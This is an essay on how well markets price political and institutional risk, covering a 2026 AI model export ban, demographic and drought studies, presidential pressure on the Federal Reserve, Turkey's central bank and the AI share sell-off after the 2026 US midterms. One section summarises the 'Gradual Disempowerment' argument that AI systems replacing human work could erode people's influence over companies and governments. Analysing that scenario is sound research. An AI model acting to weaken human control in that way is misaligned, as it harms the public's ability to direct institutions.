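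The factor is most safely described as a measure of how much the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about AI and politics. It would probably have missed the H20 restriction. The topic containing "chip" and "Nvidia" counts entirely towards socioeconomic and environmental harm, and Shen dropped the topic about China and trade because too few of its articles described harm from AI.

### Before there is an order to leak

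On the Thursday before the June 2026 ban, officials had not yet decided to impose one, so no one could have leaked it. They wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and turned to export controls only when it refused. An insider could have told a trader that the White House was worried, but not what it would do. The CIA's plots, by contrast, went through months of planning and formal approval, which gave informed traders a definite plan to trade on.

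Chinese leaders gave investors far more information. They had spent months making their intentions public, and share prices had responded. But investors did not know how severe the rules would be, and the few people who decided this had no need to consult shareholders. The laws that investors began to fear after the US midterms of November 2026 would at least go through committees and votes, and investors could read the drafts.

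Before an order like the one against Anthropic, investors can at most price in the government's general readiness to act. Suppose they see a 5% chance that the government will ever issue an order that cuts a company's value by 10%, and have no idea when it might come. The company's shares should trade about 0.5% lower than they otherwise would, and fall about 9.5% on the day of the order. Even if the price were correct all along, nobody could use it to predict when the order would come.

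A contract on the event would not have helped either, because someone has to think of the question first. Before 12 June, an exchange might have listed a contract on whether Congress would pass an AI law that year. It would have been much less likely to think of asking whether the Commerce Department would ban foreigners from using a model that had been on sale for three days.

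## Slow damage to institutions

Investors had no time to think about the ban on Anthropic's models, but they have years to respond to a slow decline in a country's institutions. The extra time should make the danger easier to price, but there is no fixed date on which a trader who ignored it loses money. The cleanest evidence on whether investors use the time comes from changes in births and droughts, because anyone could see them coming and researchers could measure their effect on profits.

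### Ten years' notice of a baby boom

Everyone who will turn 15 in the next ten years is already alive, so forecasts of the size of age groups are unusually reliable. *Demographics and Industry Returns* (DellaVigna and Pollet) gives the example of a large group of babies born in 2004, who will need school buses from 2010. School bus makers' profits will rise that year if new competitors cannot easily enter the industry. If investors used the whole forecast, they would bid up the shares in 2004, and the shares would earn ordinary returns afterwards. If they looked only five years ahead, they would not bid up the shares until 2005, and anyone who had read the birth figures could have predicted that rise in price.

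The two economists tested this on 48 US industries between 1939 and 2003. They forecast the size of each age group from population figures, birth rates and death rates, using only what people knew at the time. Household surveys, the oldest from 1935–36, showed how much people of each age spend on each product, from toys to nursing homes. Together these gave a forecast of demand growth for every industry. DellaVigna and Pollet then estimated

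next year's abnormal return = a + b × (forecast growth in years 0–5) + c × (forecast growth in years 5–10).

If investors already use the whole forecast, b and c should both be zero. If they look only about five years ahead, b should be zero and c should be positive, because each year they take one more year of the forecast into account and prices adjust.

For the 20 industries most sensitive to age, in data from 1974 to 2003, c was 8.9 and b was indistinguishable from zero. An extra percentage point of yearly demand growth five to ten years away therefore predicted an abnormal return almost 9 points higher over the next year. A full point is a large difference, and a typical difference predicted about 5 points. Demand seven years ahead predicted returns best, while demand nine or more years ahead did not predict them, presumably because investors had not yet started thinking about it. Buying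 the industries with the best long-term prospects and selling short those with the worst earned an abnormal return of about 6% a year.

The evidence is weaker than 64 years of data suggests, because it rests on a few large swings in births, such as the baby boom of the 1950s and the fall in births that followed. When DellaVigna and Pollet controlled for whatever affected all industries in a given year, c fell to 6.9 and was only marginally significant. They also cannot rule out that investors wanted a higher return for some risk the shares carried. Inattention is still a plausible explanation, partly because analysts forecast company earnings at most five years ahead.

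### Droughts and food companies

Hong, Li and Xu (2019), in *Climate risks and market efficiency*, looked for the same neglect in a danger that worsens over time. They used a drought index for 31 countries that combines temperature with soil moisture and goes back to the early 1900s. Each year from 1985 to 2014, they estimated each country's long-run trend from the data available by then and sorted the countries into five groups by trend. Over the next three years, food companies' profits fell by 0.46% of their assets in the group with the worst trends and rose by 0.61% in the group with the best.

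Food shares returned 0.33% a month above safe interest in the worst group and 0.89% in the best, a gap of about 7% a year. The ranking should not have predicted these returns, because investors could have worked it out themselves. Hong and his co-authors got similar results when they fixed the ranking at the end of 1984, and they found no comparable effect in other industries.

The result is fragile because it rests on only 31 countries. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 25 tries, and Hong and colleagues say they want to be modest about it. Wang, who discussed the study at a conference, also noted the small sample and said the drought index ignores snow and ice. *Climate Change Risk and Agriculture-Related Stocks* (2019) used a different climate index and found that its ability to predict share returns faded quickly in 2017. Investors may have started paying attention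 by then, or the pattern may have been partly luck.

Weather contracts pay according to the temperature in a given place and month. Schlenker and Taylor (2021), in *Market expectations of a warming climate*, found that the contracts' prices follow a warming trend similar to that in climate models, and fit the models better than they fit past readings from local weather stations. This appears to contradict the drought study, but the prices date from only 10 to 30 days before the contracts paid, as BloombergQuint notes. They show that traders accept climate science when payment is weeks away, which is consistent with traders neglecting the effects of warming a decade out.

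Political decline is harder to forecast than either of these cases. Investors could look up a forecast of how many seven-year-olds there would be in 2010, but nobody publishes a comparably reliable forecast of whether a central bank will still be independent in seven years. Calm prices might therefore mean either that investors are ignoring the distant future or that they have no useful information about it.

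### Tweets about the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve (Fed) is the US central bank, and a president may dismiss its governors only "for cause". Presidents often want lower interest rates than the Fed does, because cheap borrowing helps the economy quickly and the inflation comes later. Presidents Johnson and Nixon pressed the Fed to keep rates low, which contributed to the high inflation of the 1970s.

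Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019), in *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, tested whether investors expected the Fed to give in to President Trump. They collected the tweets, starting in April 2018, in which he clearly called for looser policy. Using the exact second of each tweet, they compared the price of federal funds futures, contracts that pay according to the Fed's interest rate in a given month, just before the tweet and five minutes after it. This left little time for other news to affect the price. If investors had thought the Fed immune to pressure, the tweets should not have moved it.

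The expected interest rate fell by an average of 0.26 basis points per tweet. The Fed usually changes its rate in steps of 25 basis points, so if investors were choosing between a cut and no change,

rise in the chance of a cut = 0.26 ÷ 25 ≈ 1 percentage point.

Together, the tweets lowered the expected rate by 10 basis points in contracts covering the next few Fed meetings and by 27 in those covering at least nine meetings. Contracts that expired before the next meeting, which the tweets should not have affected, barely moved.

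The average effect was about eight times larger over a full day than over five minutes. The three economists think investors needed time to absorb the tweets, but a full day also includes other news, so the five-minute figures are more trustworthy. For example, they highlight a tweet from 23 August 2019, when China also announced new tariffs on American goods and the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, gave a major speech.

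Bianchi and his co-authors also found that futures prices moved closer to the rate the Fed eventually set, as they would if traders had correctly expected the Fed to give way. The pandemic may explain part of this. The Fed cut its rate almost to zero in March 2020, so any earlier fall in the rate that futures implied for that spring looks like foresight, whatever caused it.

Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, tested whether the pattern was specific to Trump. They used three language models to search Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025 for serving politicians' public calls for lower rates, and kept a case only if at least two models agreed. Each call lowered near-term expected rates by about 1 basis point, and the effect disappeared for rates expected more than three months ahead. The effect was larger outside Trump's presidencies.

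Investors' response to political pressure was also larger when the Fed's board was politically aligned with the administration, which is hard to explain if politicians only ask for cuts when the economy needs them. The inflation rate implied by bond prices did not move. This suggests that for almost four decades investors have treated political pressure as a sign of slightly earlier rate cuts, not as a threat to the value of money.

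### Attempts to remove Fed officials

Investors reacted differently when Trump threatened dismissals. In April 2025 he called for Powell's "termination". The following Monday the dollar index, which measures the dollar against six other currencies, fell more than 1%, and the main US share indices fell more than 2%, according to IBTimes UK's *The Dollar Would Fall Off a Cliff*. Trump's new tariffs were also unsettling markets that month, so the threat explains only part of the fall.

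The evidence from 16 July 2025 is cleaner. The previous evening, Trump had shown members of Congress a draft letter dismissing Powell. On the 16th, news reports suggested that he would fire Powell soon, and about an hour later he denied it. The Kent Clark Center's *Sound as a Dollar?* treats the episode as a ready-made event study. The table compares the episode with Trump's first-term tweets.

| | Tweets about the Fed, first term | Reports that Trump would fire Powell, July 2025 |
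|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | Fell | Fell (two-year yield from 3.97% to 3.87%) |
| Long-term bond yields | Fell | Rose |
| Shares | Rose | Fell (S&P 500 by 0.6%) |
| Dollar | Fell | Fell (by almost 1%) |

The two-year yield comes from Morningstar's *Will Trump really fire Powell?*, the S&P 500 figure from Fortune (2025) and the dollar figure from KION. In July investors expected lower rates soon, as they had after the tweets, but they also demanded higher interest to lend to the US government for decades, which is consistent with fear of inflation. Shares and the dollar recovered after Trump's denial, so other news is unlikely to explain their fall. Baretti and colleagues cite preliminary work in which Frankovic and Karau find a similar pattern across Trump's second term, with falling shares and a rising gold price.

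If the reports raised the perceived chance of a dismissal by 40 percentage points, an actual dismissal would have lowered the S&P 500 by about 1.5% (0.6 ÷ 0.4) and the dollar by about 2.5%. Investors had anticipated the direction of these moves. Four days before the reports, Fortune (2025) reported that strategists at the bank ING thought an early exit "unlikely" but expected it to lower short-term yields, raise long-term ones and hurt the dollar.

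It is less clear whether investors had already priced some of the danger into long-term bonds. That week the 30-year yield rose above 5%, and its gap over short-term yields was near its widest since early 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump's escalating attacks on Federal Reserve unnerve investors* (2025). A study by the bank BBVA, described in Central Banking's *Fed independence concerns raising risk premia*, concluded that worries about the Fed were continually raising the extra return investors want for lending long-term. But Congress had also just passed a tax law that would add trillions of dollars to the national debt, which would raise long-term yields too.

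In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations, which she denies, that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. The S&P 500 rose 0.4% the next day. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep her in office while the case continues (Almazora, 2026, *Supreme Court blocks Trump's bid to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook*). The Court gave the Fed more independence than any other federal agency but did not define how much, according to *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (Daily Herald, 2026).

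A footnote to the ruling allowed Trump to try again if he gave Cook notice and a chance to respond. In October he set up a committee of three of his own officials to hear the allegations (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). On 17 November her lawyer refused to take part and called the committee a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The hearing, first planned for early November, is now due on 14 December. Kevin Warsh has meanwhile replaced Powell as chair.

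This sequence would be hard to analyse with an event study because each step was partly predictable. The justices had sounded sceptical of Trump's case in January, the ruling explained how he could try again, and the committee announced the hearing weeks in advance.

Fear of a sell-off may also have protected Powell. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent repeatedly warned White House officials that firing Powell could destabilise markets, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune. KION gives such warnings as one reason investors had grown "numb" to Trump's threats. Investors may therefore be staying calm because they expect a sell-off to stop Trump, but a sell-off can only stop him if they sell.

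### Turkey's central bank

In Turkey, neither the courts nor the markets stopped President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. He believes high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists think. In July 2018 he gained the power to appoint and dismiss the central bank's governor by decree, and he dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021.

| Date | Event | Lira against the dollar |
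|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Erdoğan dismisses Murat Çetinkaya, who had resisted rate cuts | Fell by up to 3% |
| November 2020 | Erdoğan replaces Murat Uysal with Naci Ağbal, and the finance minister resigns | Rose about 5% |
| March 2021 | Erdoğan dismisses Ağbal two days after a rate rise | Fell by up to 15% and ended the day about 8% down |
| September–December 2021 | The bank cuts its rate from 19% to 14% while inflation rises | Lost more than half its value, then partly recovered |

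Investors understood what each dismissal meant, and they rewarded Erdoğan when he appointed a governor they trusted, but they did not price in what came next. A dollar bought about 8.3 lira at the start of September 2021 and more than 18 on 20 December. The lira recovered to about 13 per dollar by the end of the year, after the government promised to compensate savers for further falls, but it had still lost about 38% of its dollar value since the start of September.

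A lender in lira earning 19% a year would have received about 6% over those four months. Leaving aside any risk premium, that would fairly compensate for roughly a one-in-six chance of a 38% loss (6 ÷ 38). By then Erdoğan had dismissed three governors and appointed a fourth who shared his views. One in six looks low in hindsight, but, as with the wars, judging investors only by a country where the loss occurred is unfair.

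### Neglect or confidence

Calm prices in the United States could mean that investors neglect slow change, as they seem to neglect distant changes in demand for toys and nursing homes. They could equally mean that investors have considered the danger and expect the courts, Congress and the Fed to withstand it. Bond yields could be low in either case, so low yields don't show which explanation is right.

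Investors' reaction on 16 July 2025 also doesn't show whether they had neglected Trump's threats to fire Powell. Scheid (2025) quoted an analyst who compared Trump's campaign to the "slow boiling of the frog", and wrote that investors seemed suddenly to realise that he might really fire Powell. That suggests neglect, since Trump had been making the threats for months. But if the reports raised the chance of a dismissal from 10% to 50%, prices should have jumped even if investors had been paying attention all along.

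The level of yields doesn't help much either. Suppose investors see a 1% chance each year that the Fed will lose its independence, and that long-term bonds would then lose 20% of their value. Investors should demand about 20 basis points of extra yield (1% × 20%), compared with none if they ignored the danger. Changes in government borrowing, growth and inflation often move long-term yields by more than 20 basis points in a month, so a researcher could hardly tell the two cases apart.

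A better test would follow the method of the drought study. Each year, a researcher could rank countries by the trend in expert ratings of their democracy or their central bank's independence, using only ratings already published, and then track the returns on their bonds and currencies. If investors neglect slow decline, the bonds and currencies of countries that are getting worse should earn poor returns, as food companies did in countries with worsening droughts. If investors price the decline correctly, those assets should earn ordinary returns, or higher ones if investors demand a risk premium.

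The order of price moves gives a second clue. A long run of falls, each on news that continued a visible trend, would suggest that investors had neglected the trend. Three of the four moves in Turkey were falls, but that sample is far too small to count as evidence.

Confidence in the Fed has been reasonable so far. Trump never fired Powell, Cook is still in office, and the Supreme Court has ruled for her once. But it did so by a single vote, and the demographic evidence suggests that prices may reflect little about events more than about five years away, so a calm bond market is better evidence about the Fed in 2028 than about the Fed in 2036.

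### Rising shares and shrinking control

Even attentive investors could fail to foresee the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper published in January 2025. Jan Kulveit and his five co-authors argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, which gives ordinary people bargaining power beyond their vote. If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, companies and governments will have less reason to take people's interests into account. This could happen without anyone seizing power, because each company or government would be replacing people in response to competition.

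Share prices could rise while institutions weaken. Suppose a company has sales of 100, pays 60 in wages and 25 in other costs, and makes a profit of 15. If AI does half of the work at a tenth of the cost, wages fall to 30, the AI costs 3 and profit rises to 42. Competition would pass some of the gain to customers, and sales might fall if many people lost their incomes. But shareholders would probably still gain as long as owners, governments and other companies kept buying the company's products. The share price does not measure how much influence the former workers have over their government.

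Government bonds could also do well while institutions weaken. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates pay for much of their spending from oil and gas, and their citizens cannot vote out their rulers, yet both borrow at lower interest rates than Brazil, a democracy. A state that taxed a few highly profitable AI companies might be a safer borrower than one that depended on taxes from millions of workers, even if it no longer responded to what its workers wanted.

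Shareholders might eventually lose control too, and in principle today's prices should reflect that risk. If profits grow 4% a year and investors discount them at 8%, about 47% of a share's value comes from profits more than 20 years away. A 10% chance that shareholders lose everything 20 years from now should therefore lower the price by almost 5% today. But a 5% rise in expected profits would hide that drop, and investors who look only about five years ahead would not price in the risk.

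Share prices might fall more visibly if people resisted. A law that protected jobs, or taxed AI profits heavily to pay for public services, would strengthen citizens' influence over the economy and reduce what shareholders expect to earn. In that case, falling AI shares would indicate that this particular political danger was decreasing.

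## The AI share sell-off after the November 2026 US midterms

On 3 November 2026 US voters gave the Democrats both houses of Congress and backed limits on data centres almost everywhere the question was on the ballot. Investors knew who had won by the next day, when share prices rose. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.56%, its biggest fall in 19 months, as investors worried about what the winners would do to the AI industry. The fall came even though bettors had thought the result likely for weeks and analysts had been warning of a backlash against AI since at least June.

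### Warnings from June to October

Evercore ISI, the research arm of a US investment bank, warned in June that opposition to AI was spreading faster than markets expected, according to 李's *科技牛市隐忧浮现* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Evercore argued that politicians would eventually have to respond to angry voters. It thought investors had barely priced in risks such as mandatory reviews of new AI models or court rulings against their developers.

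Some politicians had already responded. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, had just passed a tax on the electricity they use. New York's legislature had sent its governor a one-year ban on building large data centres, and Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide freeze. Tim Winter, who manages a fund of utility shares, said that 36 states were electing governors that year and that rising electricity bills might change how states treated data centres.

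Investors had priced in a little of this. In April, shares in several Pennsylvania utilities fell after the bank Jefferies warned that customers might struggle to pay their bills. But the wider AI boom continued. Eight companies tied to AI infrastructure accounted for nearly two thirds of the S&P 500's 7.5% gain for the year to late June.

In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and critics in Congress proposed a "kill switch" and federal vetting of models. In ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026), market analyst Ivan Feinseth called regulation a concern but said he was trying to distinguish between "a concern and a catastrophe". By then the S&P 500 was up 11% for the year, and it set a record in early October.

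Evercore's warning was right about the politics more than four months early, but it would have been hard to profit from. The S&P 500 rose for months after the warning, then fell after the midterms to a low close almost exactly at its late June level, 7.4% above where it began the year (about 6,845). An investor who sold the index on the warning and bought it back at that low would have roughly broken even.

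Data centres became a campaign issue because of their electricity and water use, their effect on household bills and the incentives states offered developers. In August, President Trump wrote that places rejecting data centres risked becoming "backwards and poor", but by October he was suggesting that companies pay residents a "dividend" to win their support (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*).

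AI shares were also falling before the vote, for largely unrelated reasons. The Nasdaq lost 1.9% on 14 October after a report of rising inflation (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026*, 2026). It lost another 2.6% on 22 October, which ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) described as the latest "shudder" for AI stocks. The ten-year government bond yield rose above 5.30% that month, making it more expensive for companies to borrow for data centres. Some investors may also have been selling because they expected the Democrats to win, but interest rates were moving too much to measure that effect cleanly.

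### The odds of a sweep

A "sweep" here means that one party wins both the House and the Senate. The prices below come from the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket.

| Date | Exchange | Contract | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kalshi | "Blue tsunami" | 55% |
| 24 October | Polymarket | Democratic sweep | 66% |
| 25 October | Kalshi | Democratic sweep | 63% |
| 1 November | Kalshi | Democratic sweep | about 70% |
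| 2 November | Kalshi | Democratic sweep | 73% |
| 3 November | Kalshi | Democrats win the Senate | 73% |
| 3 November | Kalshi | Democrats win the House | 93% |

The 55% figure for April comes from Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026), which does not define a "blue tsunami". The term may simply have meant a sweep of both chambers. If it meant something larger, such as a sweep with a big majority, the chance of an ordinary sweep must have been at least 55%, because every such tsunami would also be a sweep. This reasoning fails only if the term referred to the House alone. Bettors therefore probably thought in April that the Democrats were more likely than not to take Congress.

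The October prices come from the exchanges' own posts, quoted in two 24/7 Wall St. articles, *Democrats hit 66% odds of a congressional sweep* (2026) and *Kalshi puts Democratic midterm sweep odds at 63% heading into November* (2026). EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Democratic Control of Congress at About 70%* (2026) gives the price for 1 November. On the eve of the vote, the economist Menzie Chinn put the odds on both exchanges at about 3 to 1 in favour of a sweep (Chinn, 2026, *Prediction Markets on the Congressional Balance of Power Odds*).

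The sweep and the Senate had the same price because bettors thought the Democrats had almost no chance of winning the Senate without the House. Bettors also expected a comfortable win. *Prediction Markets Forecast Trump's Worst Nightmare* (Verbalaitis, 2026) reports a 60% price on the Democrats holding at least 53 Senate seats. Dividing that by the 73% price on their winning the Senate gives about an 82% chance that they would hold that many seats if they won the chamber. A large Democratic majority in the Senate should have only mildly surprised investors who trusted these prices.

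The Texas result should have surprised them much more. On election day, Kalshi gave the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, a 65% chance of beating the Democrat Gina Hinojosa (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Kalshi's midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*).

### The result

The Democrats flipped seven Senate seats and gained at least 39 House seats and five governorships, according to Reuters' *Democrats' Election Win Spooks AI Investors, Hammering Stocks* (2026). Hinojosa won after campaigning for an immediate halt to approvals of new data centres until the state had protections for electricity, water and other concerns. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and backed some form of restriction or ban in 40 of them.

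Reuters attributes the midterm result to broad dissatisfaction with Trump, above all over the war with Iran and the fuel prices that followed, so the whole result should not be read as a vote against AI. Newsweek found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose than those who opposed them. But Republicans were more supportive of data centres on average and lost almost everywhere, so this pattern could appear even if no voter cared about data centres.

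The ballot measures are better evidence because people voted directly on data centres, but they cover only places where opposition was strong enough to get the question onto the ballot. For investors, the voters' motives mattered less than the winners' plans, since a governor elected because of petrol prices can still halt data centres.

### Relief on Wednesday

On Wednesday 4 November the S&P 500 rose 1.6%, the Nasdaq 1.4% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 3%. It was the Dow's best day after a midterm election since 1982. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes the rise to relief that control of Congress was settled. Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief* reports that Trump had also said he would accept the result.

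This part of the week comes closest to a market price for institutional instability. If investors had feared a disputed election, shares would have traded below their value under a clean result and risen when the danger passed. If a dispute would have cut the S&P 500 by 10%, and relief explains all of the index's 1.6% rise, the market-implied probability of a dispute was about 16%. If a dispute would have cut it by 20%, the probability was about 8%. These figures are only illustrative, because oil also fell almost 8% that day, which helps most companies, and some AI shares were already falling.

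Bond investors seemed reassured too, partly because they hoped a divided government would borrow less. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by about 6 basis points on Wednesday and slipped again on Thursday, to 4.84%. By contrast, when investors thought Trump was about to fire the Fed's chair in July 2025, long-term yields rose and the dollar fell. After the midterms, bond investors showed no sign of fearing for US institutions, and investors' fears on Thursday were about companies' profits.

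### Thursday's fall and the recovery

The fear had already affected some shares on Wednesday. Vistra, a Texas-based power producer, fell 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, fell 13%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 9.9%, and Nvidia lost 3.2%. Shares in the companies that pay for most of the data centres rose, with Microsoft up 6.7% and Amazon up 6.1%.

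The selling spread across markets overnight, starting in Asia. South Korea's main index fell 5.28%, Taiwan's 3.2% and Japan's 1.79%, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). In the United States on Thursday, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.56%. Nvidia lost 9.3%, and the chip companies AMD and Micron each lost about 17%. Some sectors, such as household goods makers, were up at midday, but all 11 S&P 500 sectors closed lower.

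US stocks began to recover on Friday, when the Nasdaq rose 1.1% and the S&P 500 0.3%, although the indices in Tokyo and Seoul each fell about 6% in response to Thursday's losses (AsiaOne, 2026, *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off*). The following Wednesday, 11 November, CoreWeave rose 24.7% and the S&P 500 rose 1.3%, leaving the index close to recovering all its losses from the sell-off (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). The S&P 500 ended that week up 2.5%, its biggest weekly gain since August (Altoona Mirror, 2026, *Street notches winning week after series of turbulent days*).

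### What the sweep would have to be worth

The jump formula gives a way to check whether the sweep could have caused Thursday's fall. Set the Nasdaq at 100 before the fall and 94.44 after it, and let q be the chance of a sweep that investors had priced in. The index's value without a sweep would then be

(100 − q × 94.44) ÷ (1 − q).

With q at 80%, this comes to about 122, so the Nasdaq would have to be worth about 23% less with a sweep than without one. Kalshi's actual price of 73% gives a value of 115 and a gap of about 18%. The gap could also be wider, at about 31%, if a price of 73 cents corresponds to a true chance of about 87%, as in the pattern Le found in political contracts.

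Even 18% is hard to believe. A hostile Congress could harm AI companies mainly by passing a law. If the sweep raised the chance of a harsh law by 20 percentage points, that law would have to cut the Nasdaq by 90% to produce a gap of 18%, or by 36% if the sweep raised the chance by 50 points. Trump can also veto any such law, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

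More basically, the formula doesn't apply to Thursday, because everyone knew who had won Congress by Wednesday's close. By then q was already 100%, so the sweep itself could not cause another jump. The right window starts at Tuesday's close. The table below uses that window for the S&P 500, with the 73% price. Tuesday's close is worked back from Wednesday's rise, and the 13 November close is calculated from that week's gain.

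| Close on | S&P 500 | Change since election day | Implied effect of a sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | about 7,567 | | |
| 4 November | 7,689 | +1.6% | +6% |
| 5 November | 7,354 | −2.8% | −10% |
| 6 November | 7,377 | −2.5% | −9% |
| 13 November | about 7,560 | −0.1% | about 0 |

For the Nasdaq, the same method gives +5% on Wednesday and −14% on Thursday. A researcher could conclude that the sweep was good for shares, very bad for them or irrelevant, depending on the day they stop measuring. Snowberg and his co-authors found the same sensitivity to dates in the 2006 midterms, when including one extra news story turned a loss into a gain. In 2026, however, no single event separates the Wednesday and Thursday estimates.

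### A day's delay

Wednesday's prices make sense if limits on data centres would mostly move money from one group of companies to another. Suppliers would sell less, while Microsoft and Amazon would spend less on the AI race. Some analysts argued that political resistance might partly deflate an AI bubble without bursting it. On Thursday investors also sold shares in the big technology companies, which makes sense if those companies need the data centres to grow.

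The pessimistic argument was also public on Wednesday. Keith Parker, a strategist at the bank UBS, wrote that governors who favoured pausing data centres had won in several states, including Texas, and that tighter state regulation would probably have the biggest near-term effect on shares. A trader who sold Nvidia short at Wednesday's close would have made 9.3% in a day. Investors had also been slow to react on the night of the Brexit vote and after Trump's win in 2016.

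The delay means investors mispriced the consequences on at least one of the two days. If Thursday's prices were right, Wednesday's were far too high even though the facts were already public, and if Wednesday's were right, Thursday's sellers accepted far too little.

### How much Texas can explain

The sweep was mostly expected, but Hinojosa's win was not. The bank Wells Fargo estimates that Texas has 27% of planned US data-centre capacity. If the Texas result caused the sell-off, the prior probability q should be about 35% rather than 73%. The Nasdaq's two-day fall of 4.2% then implies that the index was worth about 6% less with Hinojosa as governor than with Abbott. That is much more plausible than 14%, but still large for one state's policy.

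If the halt had permanently cancelled every planned project in Texas, 27% of planned US building, and none had moved to another state, investors should already have priced in about 35% of the loss. The news on election night would then have been equivalent to losing roughly 18% of planned US building (0.65 × 27%). Nvidia's shares fell 12% over the two days. For the halt to explain that fall, even in this worst case for Texas, planned US data centres would have to account for about two thirds of the company's value.

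A temporary halt would do far less damage than a permanent ban. If it delayed every Texas project by a year, and investors discount future profits at 8% a year, the value of planned US building would fall by about 2% (27% × 8%). Hinojosa promised a pause until protections were in place, which is closer to a temporary halt.

Investors may reasonably have treated Texas as a sign of what other states would do. If a Democrat could win there while promising to halt data centres, politicians elsewhere might copy her, and the 40 successful ballot measures also suggested this. This helps to explain why the losses spread beyond companies with projects in Texas. The much larger losses on Thursday need another explanation, because the Texas result was known on election night. The best evidence for a Texas effect is therefore Wednesday's falls in Vistra, Vertiv and CoreWeave.

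### Other news and a nervous market

Some of Thursday's news had nothing to do with the election. Shares in the chip designers Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11% after weak results, and oil prices recovered from Wednesday's drop. AP's reporters also mention an older worry that higher borrowing costs would slow the building of data centres. Bond yields were falling that week, so that worry could not have triggered Thursday's sell-off.

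Chip shares were also prone to very large falls on little news. In June the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, lost 7.9% in a day after South Korean media reported that the memory-chip maker SK Hynix was slowing an expansion. On 5 November the index was down about 11% at its lowest point. The June fall suggests that the election need not have revealed a great deal of new information to cause the November losses. It may only have given nervous investors a reason to sell shares they already thought were too expensive.

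Dan Ives, an analyst known for his optimism about technology shares, told Newsweek that Thursday's sellers were acting as if the election would end the building of AI data centres in the US, which he was sure it would not. He called the sell-off a buying opportunity like those of March 2020 and April 2025. These examples are selective, since strong recoveries followed both, but his call proved right over the following week.

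AMD's share price moves fit his view. The shares rose 1% on Wednesday after good results, fell more than 17% on Thursday and rose about 11% on Friday, recovering about half of the loss. Investors seem unlikely to have learned anything about US politics in two days that would justify both the fall and the rebound.

The recovery of the whole market also suggests that investors overestimated the damage. Between 5 and 11 November, the S&P 500 climbed back above its election-day close, although nobody had reversed the ballot measures and Hinojosa had not dropped her promise. Other good news explains some of this. The data-centre company IREN reported strong results and new contracts, Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, announced a share buyback of up to $25 billion, and employers had hired many more people than economists expected. But none of these seems large enough to offset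 a 4.4% fall if that fall had been a sensible estimate of the damage.

The recovery is weaker evidence about AI shares than about the market as a whole, because the S&P 500 can rise while its AI companies stay down. AI shares then weakened again, and the S&P 500 fell for five days in a row to 18 November, its longest losing streak since June. AP's *Wall Street sees its longest losing streak since June* (2026) attributes the streak to uncertainty about how much strength the AI boom had left. AI shares fell again on 19 November. The reports attribute the falls to doubts about the boom rather than to the new Congress, but these explanations are not fully separate, because a Congress that slowed the build-out would also weaken the boom.

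Most likely, the election did modest harm to companies that build and supply data centres, investors began to price this in on Wednesday, and existing worries about AI turned it into a general sell-off on Thursday. Wednesday's losses in the most exposed companies are the best measure of the political effect, because Thursday's index figures reflect too many other influences.

### Bettors, polls and forecasting models

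Bettors did well on the main question. They gave the eventual outcome a 73% chance, which was a reasonable forecast, and prices had favored it since spring. Williams (2026) found in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that the exchanges largely beat late polls at predicting the winners of several key races. But a handful of races picked after the result is weak evidence, and the same is true of the upsets in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

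A *New York Times* analysis gives a better comparison because it covers the whole campaign and tests the exchanges against forecasting models, which turn polls and other indicators into odds. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes its finding that the exchanges did no better than the models for most of the race, but did better close to election day, when the forecasts and polls were out of date.

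This result is less impressive for the exchanges because most of their advantage came when little time was left to act on the information. Traders can also read the models, so a contract price should be at least as good as the published forecast unless bettors add errors. For most of the campaign, traders seem to have added no information beyond what was in the models. For someone trying to foresee political trouble months ahead, a free forecasting model would have been about as useful as Kalshi's prices, despite the $2.5 billion traded there.

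Reuters quotes an unnamed person familiar with the matter as saying that Polymarket's forecasts are about 98% accurate. That figure is nearly meaningless unless we know which contests it covers. Suppose 90 races out of 100 are so safe that anyone could name the winner. A forecaster who gets those right but misses two of the other ten is 98% accurate overall and wrong in a fifth of the competitive races.

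A fairer method is the Brier score, which is the square of a forecast's error. It is zero for a forecast that gave 100% to the actual outcome and 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Kalshi's 73% on a Democratic sweep scores 0.07 (0.27²), and its 35% on Hinojosa scores 0.42 (0.65²). As with Brexit, one bad score does not show that the price was wrong.

Bettors also failed to predict Democrat Annie Andrews's Senate win in conservative South Carolina. Fraser (2026) cites experts in *What prediction markets told us about the midterm election* who said the exchanges had missed several historic and surprising wins. Wilson (2026) argues in *The House Won, Sort Of* that bettors were right about most races but wrong on the questions that mattered most.

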